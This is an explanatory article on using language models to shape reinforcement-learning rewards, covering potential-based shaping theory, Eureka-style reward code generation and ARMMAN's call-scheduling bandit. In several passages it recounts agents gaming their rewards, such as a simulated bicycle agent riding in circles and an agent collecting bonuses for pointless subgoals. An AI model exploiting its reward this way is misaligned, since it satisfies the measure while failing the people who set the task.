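# Using Language Models to Shape Rewards So That Reinforcement-Learning Agents Serve Both a Task and Human Preferences

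## Task rewards, human preferences and the idea of shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a designer decides beforehand what it will be given for. The agent learns to do well only at what the reward measures. Designers usually write the reward with one task in mind, so it can leave out much that people care about.

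One remedy uses a large language model. Someone states a preference in ordinary words, the language model turns it into an extra reward, and the agent trains on both this preference reward, $R_h$, and the original task reward, $R_{\text{base}}$. Together they make up the shaped reward. When the two conflict, a person's judgment or a number in a formula must determine how much task performance to give up for the preference.

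### States, actions and returns

A robot might carry parcels from a gate to a front door, with a flower bed on the direct route. The *state* is the robot's current situation, here its position on a grid. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring square. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. After every action, the robot enters a new state and receives a *reward*, for example 10 when the parcel reaches the door and 0 for any other step.

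What counts is the total over the whole trip, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The discounted total is the *return*, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write in the standard way as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Suppose the route across the flowers takes three steps, the path around them takes six, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Crossing gives a return of $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$ and going around gives $10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9$, so a robot following the optimal policy always tramples the flowers.

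Now the owner adds a penalty $p$ for stepping on the flowers, which happens on the second step of the short route. The short route is then worth $8.1 - 0.9p$, which is more than the long route's 5.9 as long as $p$ is below about 2.4. A penalty of 2 therefore doesn't change the robot's route, but a penalty of 3 sends it round the flowers. The *task utility* $U$, the expected total of the task reward alone, then falls from 8.1 to 5.9. By choosing 3 over 2, the owner has decided, perhaps without realizing it, that protecting the flowers is worth a slower delivery.

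### Why preferences go missing from the task reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has a similar example, in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The owner can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but that doesn't protect the other things in the room. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to all the others, in which case even a tiny gain on the task makes damaging them worthwhile.

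Lack of foresight is only part of the explanation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) also points to sources of value that are hard to measure and to the cost of engineering. Designers get even obvious concerns such as safety wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For nine of the reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. One of the nine came from a racing game. Omitting passenger comfort is a less obvious mistake. If the reward function includes progress but not comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that passengers hate.

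Priorities also change after the designer has finished the objective. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) describes managers of public programmes who want, for instance, more attention to elderly patients during flu season. These managers often lack the expertise to rewrite an optimisation function, and they have good reason to keep the existing one, since it may reflect years of consultation and experience.

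### Three meanings of "preference"

In much of the literature, a preference is a comparison between two behaviours. A person watches two of the robot's trips and picks the better one, and from many of these picks a program fits a reward function that scores the chosen trips higher. Developers of language models train reward models this way from pairs of answers, as Yang and colleagues explain. Comparisons are easy to give, but each carries little information. Someone who picks the longer trip, for example, has not revealed whether the flowers were the reason. Comparisons are also only one kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) examines six, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

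A preference can also be an instruction in words, such as "keep off the flowers unless the parcel is urgent". Words can carry a reason or an exception that a comparison leaves out. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) tested a method between comparisons and instructions, in which people told a robot in words how its movement should differ. Participants rated that method 23.9% higher on average than learning from plain comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. The drawback is that words can be vague. In an example from *VORTEX*, a health planner asks the system to "prioritize elderly patients slightly more than younger patients", even at a marginal loss of short-term utility, but doesn't specify how much "slightly" means.

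The last meaning is a target for how outcomes are distributed. If the owner will accept one trip in twenty across the flower bed, no single trip breaks the rule, and only the record over many trips can. Xiong and Tambe define, for a policy $\pi$ and people with features $z$,

$$D_\pi(z) = \frac{\text{number served who have features } z}{\text{total number served}}$$

and they measure a violation by the divergence between $D_\pi$ and a preferred distribution, a quantity that is zero when the two match and grows as they come apart. The share of all services that goes to a named group is that group's *coverage*.

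The manager gives an instruction in words, but the evaluation needs a target distribution, and the two are easy to confuse. Xiong and Tambe acknowledge that the divergence is ill-defined when the instruction contains no exact target, and they have the language model supply one. An agent can therefore match that target and still not do what the manager meant.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

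In its classical sense, shaping means adding rewards that help an agent learn a task. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door may wander for a very long time before finding it, and a small extra reward for each step closer can shorten the search. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a designer who adds a term $F$ to the reward $R$, trains the agent on $R + F$, and still judges it on $R$ alone. The idea comes from B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning in the 1930s. In its best-known failure, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress on a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping, introduced a year later, adds a reward that provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

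The flower penalty is shaping in a different sense, because it is meant to change which policy is best. If the robot still took the short cut after training, the penalty would have failed. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) make the same distinction in *IncentRL* when they ask whether preferences serve as guidance or as an additional task requirement. Confusing the two senses causes trouble because a designer who wants faster learning needs the extra reward to leave the best policy unchanged, but a proof that it does so also shows that it cannot produce the different behaviour another designer might want.

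Researchers use the term "reward shaping" inconsistently. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes in a footnote that the literature sometimes applies it to arbitrary changes in the reward. Yang and colleagues' definition covers both speeding up learning and biasing the agent towards desired behaviour, as long as the optimal policy does not change substantially.

The same term can do either job, depending on its size. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty for outcomes that differ from a preferred distribution, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. They tested it on a grid puzzle in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a penalty that rises with distance from a target. With $\beta = 0.01$, the agents succeeded 98% of the time on average, against 90.5% without the penalty. Each setting had only three training runs, so the difference is suggestive at most. They also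 analyse a single decision between an action that earns a reward of 1 and an action that earns nothing but matches the preference exactly. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.72, the action that earns nothing is the best choice.

Designers may not notice when rewards meant to guide learning have changed the task. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping. They examined eight of those closely, and none explicitly separated its shaping terms from the true reward. Faster learning can look like success even when the extra terms have changed the ranking of policies. In one case, a car rewarded for staying near the centre of the track did so at the expense of the best racing line.

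### Restless bandits and the ARMMAN phone programme

Xiong and Tambe draw on a real allocation problem from India, as Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did before them in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*. The non-profit ARMMAN runs a programme that sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages, each a minute or two long and timed to the stage of pregnancy or the child's age. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but the staff can call only a few hundred of many thousands each week.

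The standard model for this is the *restless bandit*. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines and has to choose which arms to pull. In the ARMMAN model, each mother is an arm and calling her is a pull. She is "engaging" in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The bandit is restless because mothers move between the two states whether or not anyone calls them. Each week the planner may call at most $K$ mothers. The reward is $R(s) = s$, which is 1 for each engaging mother and 0 for the others.

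Finding the best schedule exactly is intractable in general, so ARMMAN's system uses a shortcut that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. The planner receives a hypothetical subsidy for every week in which a particular mother gets no call. If the subsidy is tiny, the planner still calls her whenever a call would help. As the subsidy rises, it reaches a level where calling and not calling are equally good. That level is her *Whittle index*, and the programme calls the $K$ mothers with the highest indices.

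Suppose a disengaged mother has a 20% chance of listening next week without a call and a 60% chance with one, while an engaged mother has a 90% chance without a call and 95% with one. If we count only next week and ignore the discount, their indices are 0.40 and 0.05. The full index also counts later weeks. Because the index measures the difference a call makes, a mother who is almost certain to drop out with or without a call has a low index.

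Nobody knows these probabilities in advance. In the first field study, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) estimated them by sorting the records of 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters. They then randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups and followed them for seven weeks. One group received no calls initiated by ARMMAN. In each of the other two, health workers made about 225 calls a week, following the Whittle index in one group and the order of enrolment in the other. The group without calls had 1,944 cumulative drops in engagement. Calls by Whittle index prevented 622 of them, a statistically significant reduction of 32.0% ($p = 0.044$). Calls by enrolment order prevented 101, which was not a statistically significant reduction. The difference between the two calling methods was also not significant at the usual 0.05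 level ($p = 0.098$).

A later trial with 9,000 mothers compared two ways of estimating the probabilities. Verma and colleagues report that training the prediction model directly on the quality of the resulting call schedule cut engagement drops by 31%, compared with 10% for predicting first and scheduling afterwards. The system went into regular use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

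It is less certain that more listening leads to better health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 34,453 mothers and later interviewed about 1,550 of them, asking 23 questions on health knowledge and behaviour. In the first two of three enrolment cohorts, 30.6% of the mothers who had received calls were still taking calcium after delivery, against 24.4% of comparable mothers who had not ($p = 0.041$). More of them also reported a birth weight of 2.5 kilograms or above, which the paper treats as a sign of health knowledge ($p = 0.008$). The gain for iron tablets was not significant at the usual 0.05 level ($p = 0.098$), most other answers showed no significant change, and the third cohort showed no significant differences. With 23 questions, chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05. The link from listening to health is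 plausible but weakly supported, so even this carefully chosen task reward is based on a proxy for health.

All of these field results concern a fixed reward that people chose at the outset without a language model. That reward, $R(s) = s$, counts every mother equally. If calls work best on better-educated mothers, those mothers get the high indices, and nothing in the reward offsets this. Behari and colleagues describe shifting calls towards disadvantaged groups as a persistent difficulty for ARMMAN.

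A programmer could write a new reward by hand each time priorities change. A language model takes over that step: it reads an informal instruction and returns code for a reward function, or a list of scores for different kinds of people. Behari and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro a one-line command and a list of the features on record, such as age, education and income, and had it write the code. They tested the result only in simulation. Their generated function takes the place of the task reward altogether, which in Bahrpeyma's terms is reward replacement and falls outside shaping proper. Xiong and Tambe keep the task reward and add to it:

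$$R_{\text{shaped}} = R_{\text{base}} + R_h(z)$$

If new reward code replaces the original reward, a mother's listening counts only as far as the new code includes it. Adding $R_h$ to the original reward preserves the value of listening, and the size of $R_h$ then determines how much listening the programme gives up for the preference, just as the size of the penalty determined the trade-off in the flower bed example.

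## Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. Their method starts with a score for every state, the *potential*, written $\Phi(s)$. States near the goal usually get high scores. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward. A move to a state with a much higher score brings a bonus, and the move back costs something. Whatever scores the designer picks, the policies that are optimal with the extra reward are exactly the ones that were optimal without it.

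### Why the extra rewards cancel

Over a trip of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and last appears twice in this sum, with opposite signs. State $s_1$, for instance, contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when the agent arrives and $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the task goes on forever and the scores are bounded, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero because $\gamma$ is less than 1, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

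Shaping also preserves the ranking of actions in each state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the value after shaping as $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action. Klassen's lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), adds that the shift applies to every policy, optimal or not. A policy whose expected return was 1 below the best before shaping is still 1 below it afterwards.

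For example, suppose the parcel robot's owner tries to protect the flowers with a potential of −3 on the flower bed and 0 everywhere else. On the three-step route, the robot enters the bed on its second step and receives $0.9 \times (-3) = -2.7$, which is worth −2.43 after discounting. It leaves the bed on its third step and receives $0 - (-3) = 3$, which is worth +2.43 after discounting. The two rewards cancel, so the route still returns 8.1 and the robot still tramples the flowers, although an ordinary penalty of 3 was enough to make it go around the bed.

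The refund also stops an agent from riding in circles, as the agent did in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where it received a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of $3 - 2 = 1$, so without discounting the agent can accumulate unlimited reward by repeating them. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 with each state towards the goal, the step back subtracts an extra 3, and the loop totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

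Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma explains it, suppose an extra reward depends only on the transition and must preserve the optimal policies in every environment, whatever the dynamics and task reward. Then it must have the potential form, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor and adding a constant. Other extra rewards can still leave the best policy unchanged in some environments. The ordinary flower penalty of 2 doesn't have the potential form, but it left the robot's route unchanged because the detour was so long. With a four-step detour, worth about 7.3, the same penalty would have sent the robot round, since crossing would have been worth only 6.3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in one given task.

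None of this guarantees faster learning. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, as Klassen notes, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. In a 2003 result that Bahrpeyma reviews, Eric Wiewiora considered simple agents that keep a table of value estimates and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. For these agents, shaping with $\Phi$ produces the same behaviour as starting the estimates at $\Phi$, so the potential works as a first guess that experience then corrects.

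### Language models as the source of the scores

Designers have traditionally written potentials by hand, for example from the distance to the goal. A language model can instead supply them from a description of the task. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose asking the model for a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal. They use this number, multiplied by a constant, as $\Phi$. The theorem guarantees that even wrong scores leave the optimal policies unchanged, though they may slow learning badly. Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes reward code, have no such guarantee, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says it does not claim one for its own generated rewards.

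In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested how much error an agent can tolerate. They showed small vision-language models pairs of images of a simulated robot arm, asked which image was closer to the goal, and fitted a potential to the answers. Across seven tasks, the models were right in 48% to 75% of the comparisons where they stated a preference. Always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. In the main comparison, which covered five of these tasks, agents with the potential learned faster than agents with only the task reward. When the researchers instead added a learned score directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five. These results fit the theory, but the comparison is small, with five training runs per setting.

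They also replaced the vision-language model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they controlled, and did 20 training runs at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Mostly wrong labels tended to hold the agents back at first, but the agents eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong.

An earlier method also rewarded differences between scores, mainly to cope with a language model's uncertainty. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, had language models rank pairs of consecutive states by progress towards a goal. They then fitted a score $\sigma(s)$ on the standard assumption that the probability of ranking state $a$ above state $b$ is

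$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma(a) - \sigma(b))}}$$

Suppose the researchers ask about the same pair many times and the model ranks $a$ above $b$ in a fraction $q$ of its answers. The scores that best fit that pair alone satisfy $\sigma(a) - \sigma(b) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The difference is about 2.2 when $q$ is 90%, about 0.4 when it is 60%, and zero when it is 50%. The agent's reward is the difference between successive scores, so the agent receives almost nothing for a move that the model cannot rank consistently.

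The method needed either a good model or repeated questions to a weaker one. In grid puzzles with locked doors, GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of pairs correctly, and the agents learned quickly. Mixtral and the smallest Llama 3 model ranked only 54% to 65% correctly, and the agents failed when each pair was asked about once. Lin and colleagues also tested artificial rankings that were right 60% of the time. With these, using ten answers per pair raised the average return over three training runs on the hardest puzzle from zero to nearly the optimum.

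Repeating the question helps if the model's errors are independent. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a single answer is wrong for 40% of pairs. With ten answers, the majority is wrong for only about 17% of pairs, and the answers split evenly for another 20%, which pushes the score difference towards zero. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers look certain and the mistake produces a large reward. Something like this may have happened in a simulated hopping task, where weaker models encouraged the hopper to move faster when it only needed to keep moving forward. Using the score itself as the reward worked better there. Lin's (2025) master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, extends the method to teams by having the language model rank states from each agent's point of view.

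Lin and colleagues call their reward potential-based, but the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. They leave out $\gamma$ and use the reward in place of the task reward. The missing discount matters because

$$\sigma(s') - \sigma(s) = \big[\gamma\,\sigma(s') - \sigma(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s')$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The rest rewards the agent for being in high-scoring states, so mistakes in the scores can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko likewise warn that this method can learn sub-optimal policies. An exact potential would not have worked here either, because without a task reward, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have nothing to learn. Lin and colleagues have shown a good way to handle inconsistent rankings, but not a way to preserve a task's best policy.

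### End states and changing subgoals

The proof holds only if the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, disappears. In a task that ends after a few steps, it doesn't disappear by itself, and its size depends on where and when the agent finishes. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Müller and Kudenko build this into their potential, and Bahrpeyma warns that a potential learned from data won't satisfy this condition unless the designer imposes it.

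A small example from Hounwanou and colleagues shows what happens otherwise. An agent starts in state $s_0$ and can move forward to $s_1$ and then to $s_2$, where the task ends. The last move pays 1. The only other action, in either of the first two states, costs 0.1 and puts the agent in $s_0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to go forward twice, for a return of 0.9. The researchers compared all four deterministic policies under four potentials:

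| Potential | Best return from $s_0$ after shaping | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.90 | forward, forward |
| 1 everywhere | 0.71 | forward, forward |
| Signs reversed | 1.40 | forward, forward |
| Adversarial, with values 10 to 20 times the base reward | −5.05 | forward, forward |

The best policy never changes, as the theorem predicts. In the second row, with a potential of 1 at the start and zero at the end, the return should be $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. The reported return is 0.71, which equals $0.9 - 1 + 0.81$, so the terminal state must have kept its potential of 1, discounted to $0.9^2 = 0.81$ after two steps. The extra 0.81 does no harm here because it makes finishing more attractive, and finishing was already best.

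Other terminal potentials can change the best policy. Suppose the terminal state has a potential of −2 and the other states have 0. The last move then gives a reward of $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, so going forward twice returns −0.72. Shuttling between $s_0$ and $s_1$ forever returns about −0.47, so the best policy is never to finish. The language-model scores that Hounwanou and colleagues propose cannot be negative, but if a bad ending, such as a dropped parcel, keeps a high score, the agent gains by ending there.

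Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, overlooks the same condition when shaping the reward of a language model in training. Here the state is the text so far, and the terminal state is the finished response. Without discounting, Chu's token-by-token terms add up to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the bare prompt. This sum depends on the policy, because the policy chooses the response, but Chu concludes that it does not. Setting the potential of every finished response to zero would restore the guarantee, but the terms would then have the same total for every response to a prompt. That would defeat their purpose, since Chu trains them to separate good responses from bad ones. Adding the terms raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, from 84.3% to 90.8%. The new objective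 may well be better, but the theorem does not guarantee that it has the same best policy as the old one.

The proof by Hounwanou and colleagues also has a gap of its own. Their agent works through a list of subgoals that a language model has planned, and the potential $\Phi(s,g)$ depends on the current subgoal $g$. The shaping term keeps that subgoal fixed throughout a step:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g)$$

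Suppose the agent completes $g$ on arriving in $s'$. The next step starts with a new subgoal $g'$ and subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$, so the arrival and departure terms no longer cancel. Each change of subgoal leaves a residue of

$$\gamma\,\big[\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s', g')\big]$$

The residues leave the best policy unchanged if they are zero or add up to the same total under every policy, but usually neither condition will hold. A subgoal that the agent has just completed should score close to 1, and the next one will often score much lower. The agent then collects a bonus for every subgoal it completes, whether or not the subgoal helps with the task.

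Suppose the planner sets the garden shed as the parcel robot's first subgoal. The visit is pointless and makes the trip four steps long, so the task return falls from 8.1 to $10 \times 0.9^3 \approx 7.29$. Let $\Phi$ be 1 at the shed while the shed is the current subgoal, and 0 otherwise. If the robot reaches the shed on its first step, it earns an extra 0.9. No later step subtracts this reward, because the subgoal has changed by the time the robot leaves. The detour's total return is now 8.19, slightly more than the direct route's, so the best policy has changed.

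The repair is to use the new subgoal on arrival:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g)$$

Every arrival now uses the same score as the next departure, so the sum telescopes again. The robot earns nothing extra at the shed, the detour is worth 7.29, and the direct route is best. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a more general version, in which the potential may depend on all the states the agent has visited. Bahrpeyma describes the same rule for potentials that a designer revises during training, where the version that scores an arrival must also score the next departure.

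Hounwanou and colleagues could not have found the gap with the checks they ran. Their three-state example has no subgoals, and they switched shaping off in their one training experiment, a puzzle with a key and a door, because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. But pointless subgoals are a realistic worry. When they had a mid-sized Qwen model plan 20 such tasks, its plans contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the reference plans. With the original shaping term, an agent could earn a bonus for each one it completed.

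### Why a costly preference needs a different reward

Suppose the designer gets all of this right, with zero potential at the end and consistent subgoals. The potential still cannot make the robot give up task performance for the flowers. To keep the numbers simple, let the route across the flower bed have a task return of 10 and the route around it a return of 9. The owner wants the robot to go around. The argument that no potential can secure this has three premises:

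1. Under potential-based shaping, the policies that are optimal for the shaped reward are exactly those that are optimal for the task.
2. The preference is costly, meaning that no task-optimal policy satisfies it.
3. Training ends with a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward.

The trained agent therefore violates the preference. If the starting state has a potential of 4, the short route through the flowers is worth 6 and the route around them is worth 5. If the potential is −100, the routes are worth 110 and 109. Crossing the flowers is worth 1 more whatever the potential. An ordinary penalty that subtracts 2 from the short route's return makes the routes worth 8 and 9, so the robot goes around.

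A better language model wouldn't help, because the theorem makes the optimal policies independent of the model's scores. This protects the task from the model's mistakes, but it also means that even scores that capture the owner's wishes perfectly can't change which policies are optimal. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes this limit for a potential based on the likely length of a language model's output. Such shaping gives feedback as the output is generated but does not directly reward short outputs. Someone who wants shorter answers, even if they are somewhat worse, needs a different reward.

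The argument doesn't apply when the robot can satisfy a preference without losing any task reward. If both routes returned 10, for example, premise 2 would be false. Even then, the potential would leave the two routes tied, so the robot's choice would depend on how it explored and broke ties. A designer could use the potential to draw early exploration towards the detour, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot would keep taking it. An ordinary penalty of any size would break the tie in favour of sparing the flowers.

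Premise 3 is the weakest in practice, because real training often stops before the agent has found an optimal policy. If the potential works as a first guess, high scores along the detour could lead the robot to try that route first and keep using it for a while. With more experience it would learn that the short cut returns more and switch, so longer training would remove a preference that relies on stopping early. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on entirely wrong labels, and the effect of the bad guidance similarly wore off as training went on.

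The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which large neural networks may never reach. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment in which adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably changed how well shaping worked. A potential could therefore have a lasting effect on an agent's behaviour. But the designer can't use the theorem to predict the direction of that effect or how much it will reduce task performance, so a potential is a poor way to make an agent follow a preference.

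Another idea is to convert an ordinary preference reward into potential form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how a 2015 method tried to do this for any reward, using potentials that also depend on the action and the time. Researchers later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy, and proposed shrinking the extra reward during training so that the guarantee holds by the end. Neither version reliably protects the flowers. The robot ends up on the short route if the conversion preserves the optimal policies, and if an error in the conversion does change the route, any benefit to the flowers is accidental.

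The owner can include the flower penalty in the task reward itself, which makes the detour the best policy, by 9 to 8. A potential can then help the robot find that route sooner, and the theorem guarantees that the best policy will still avoid the flowers and make the delivery. The owner still has to choose the size of the penalty, because the preference depends on it.

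## How a language model turns a stated preference into a reward

The owner of the parcel robot says, "Keep off the flowers unless the parcel is urgent." To train on this preference, the robot needs a numerical reward. A language model can write code that calculates the reward, or it can read a description of what the robot has just done and return a score. Alternatively, a person or the model can compare pairs of trips, and a program can fit a reward to the choices. Yang and colleagues group the rewards for training language models themselves in much the same way: rules, scores from a judging model, and rewards learned from comparisons.

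The owner's sentence contains no number, but the robot goes round the flowers instead of taking the short cut only if the penalty is above about 2.4. Each method of turning the sentence into a reward sets the size of the penalty in a different place, and not all of them keep the reward for delivering the parcel.

### Writing the reward as code

For the flower bed, a language model might return this function:

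```python
def reward_fn(reward, on_flowers, urgent):
    penalty = 3 if on_flowers and not urgent else 0
    return reward - penalty
```

The owner can read the reward function before training starts and check that it includes the exception for urgent parcels and a penalty of 3 for trampling the flowers. A penalty of 2 would have looked just as sensible, but the robot would have kept trampling them.

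This function preserves the task reward by taking it as an input and passing it on. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses this kind of interface. Many other systems hide the environment's reward and have the model write a new one.

Text2Reward and Eureka, both from 2023, did much to establish the practice of having a language model write the reward as code. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) report in *The End of Reward Engineering* that Text2Reward's agents succeeded more than 94% of the time on new locomotion tasks, and that people's feedback could guide revisions of the code. Eureka's rewards, written by GPT-4, beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

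Eureka works in rounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that implements 14 methods of this type, shows one round for a robot arm learning to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and Eureka trained a separate policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best function and showed the model how each of the function's components, such as the terms for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

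Eureka uses a measure of the task to decide which reward function to keep and to give the model feedback for its next revision, but the agent trains only on the generated function. Choosing by task score works against any preference that lowers that score. Suppose one candidate penalises the robot for stepping on the flowers, another doesn't, and the task score measures only how quickly the parcel arrives. If crossing the flowers is faster, Eureka keeps the candidate without the penalty, and the next round builds on a function that omits the preference.

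Some successors make the selection differently. REvolve has people compare the resulting behaviours, so their preferences can influence the selection. RDA shows images of the agent's attempts to a vision-language model, which rates how far the agent has completed the task. In the benchmark, RDA gave less consistent results on assistive-care and humanoid tasks, probably because a camera shows whether a button is down much more clearly than whether a robot has properly bathed a patient.

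Training an agent on every candidate reward takes much more computation than generating the code. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a tree of candidate rewards, ran Eureka with its default of 16 functions per round. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that each call to the language model in such a system leads to thousands of training updates. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) still uses a Eureka-style loop as a baseline, now with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but limits it to two rounds of two candidates.

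More elaborate searches have not clearly produced better results. *EvoNav* (2026) treats reward functions for robot navigation as a population, and has the language model mutate and combine them. But in the benchmark's tests of 30 design choices across several methods, only four clearly helped, and they were simple ones such as summarising the feedback. Most generated functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the weights. In a function that combines delivery speed with the flower preference, adjusting the weights changes how much speed the agent will give up for the flowers, and the owner has to reread the code after each round to notice the change.

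### From a command to a call schedule

Behari and colleagues built their Decision-Language Model around the same kind of loop, for ARMMAN's phone calls. One of their 16 test commands was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The system handles it in five steps:

1. The prompt contains the command and the mothers' recorded features as numbered yes-or-no items. It asks Gemini Pro for one line of Python that increases with the mother's engagement state $s$.
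2. Gemini proposes two functions. In a published example, they were $3s + 4s\,[\text{aged 31–60}]$ and $0.1s + 2s\,[\text{aged 41–60}]$, where a bracket equals 1 for mothers in that age range and 0 for the rest.
3. The program trains a calling policy under each function, in a simulation of 48 mothers drawn from ARMMAN's records.
4. It runs each policy and calculates, for every group, the share of all engaged weeks that came from that group. Women aged 51–60, the oldest band on the list and an odd one for a maternal programme, accounted for 28.17% under the broader function and 31.65% under the narrower one.
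5. Gemini reads these shares alongside the command and picks a function, here the narrower one, which goes into the next prompt as an example. The experiments used two rounds.

The shares in step 4 differ from coverage because they measure who listened, not who received calls. They also omit total listening, so if a function cut listening by a fifth in every group, its shares would stay the same. Gemini therefore chose between functions without information about how much the preference reduced listening.

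The chosen function entirely replaces the task reward $R(s) = s$. It still rewards listening, because the prompt requires a reward that increases with $s$, but Gemini sets how much listening adds to the reward for each group.

To test the system, Behari and colleagues wrote a reference reward function for each command, which they took to be its correct reading. For the older mothers it was $0.1s + 2s\,[\text{aged 51–60}]$. A week of listening is worth 2.1 from a woman in the oldest band and 0.1 from anyone else, and this ratio of 21 to 1 is a strange reading of "slightly". If we count only next week, a call that raises an older woman's chance of listening by 5 percentage points is worth 0.105, and a call that raises a younger woman's chance by 40 points is worth 0.04. The older woman gets the call, although calling the younger one would add eight times as much expected listening. In another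 published example, Gemini's final function was $s + 0.2s\,[\text{oldest}]$, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. That is closer than the reference function to the ordinary meaning of the command, but it would be judged less accurate when compared with that reference.

On a scale where random calls score 0 and a policy trained on the yardstick reward scores 1, the system averaged 0.93. Without the extra stage, which adds the outcome shares and the second round, it scored 0.87, and the old reward scored 0.57. The appendix's scores for individual commands average slightly less, 0.92 with the extra stage and 0.85 without it. The stage significantly improved the result for eight commands and lowered it for four. All these scores use the yardstick reward, so they don't measure the loss in total listening.

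The prompt also made the test easier than it looks, because it included a worked example for a different command, with the answer $0.1s + 2s\,[\text{older and rich}]$. All 16 yardsticks have that form and those two weights, so Gemini mainly had to find the right features.

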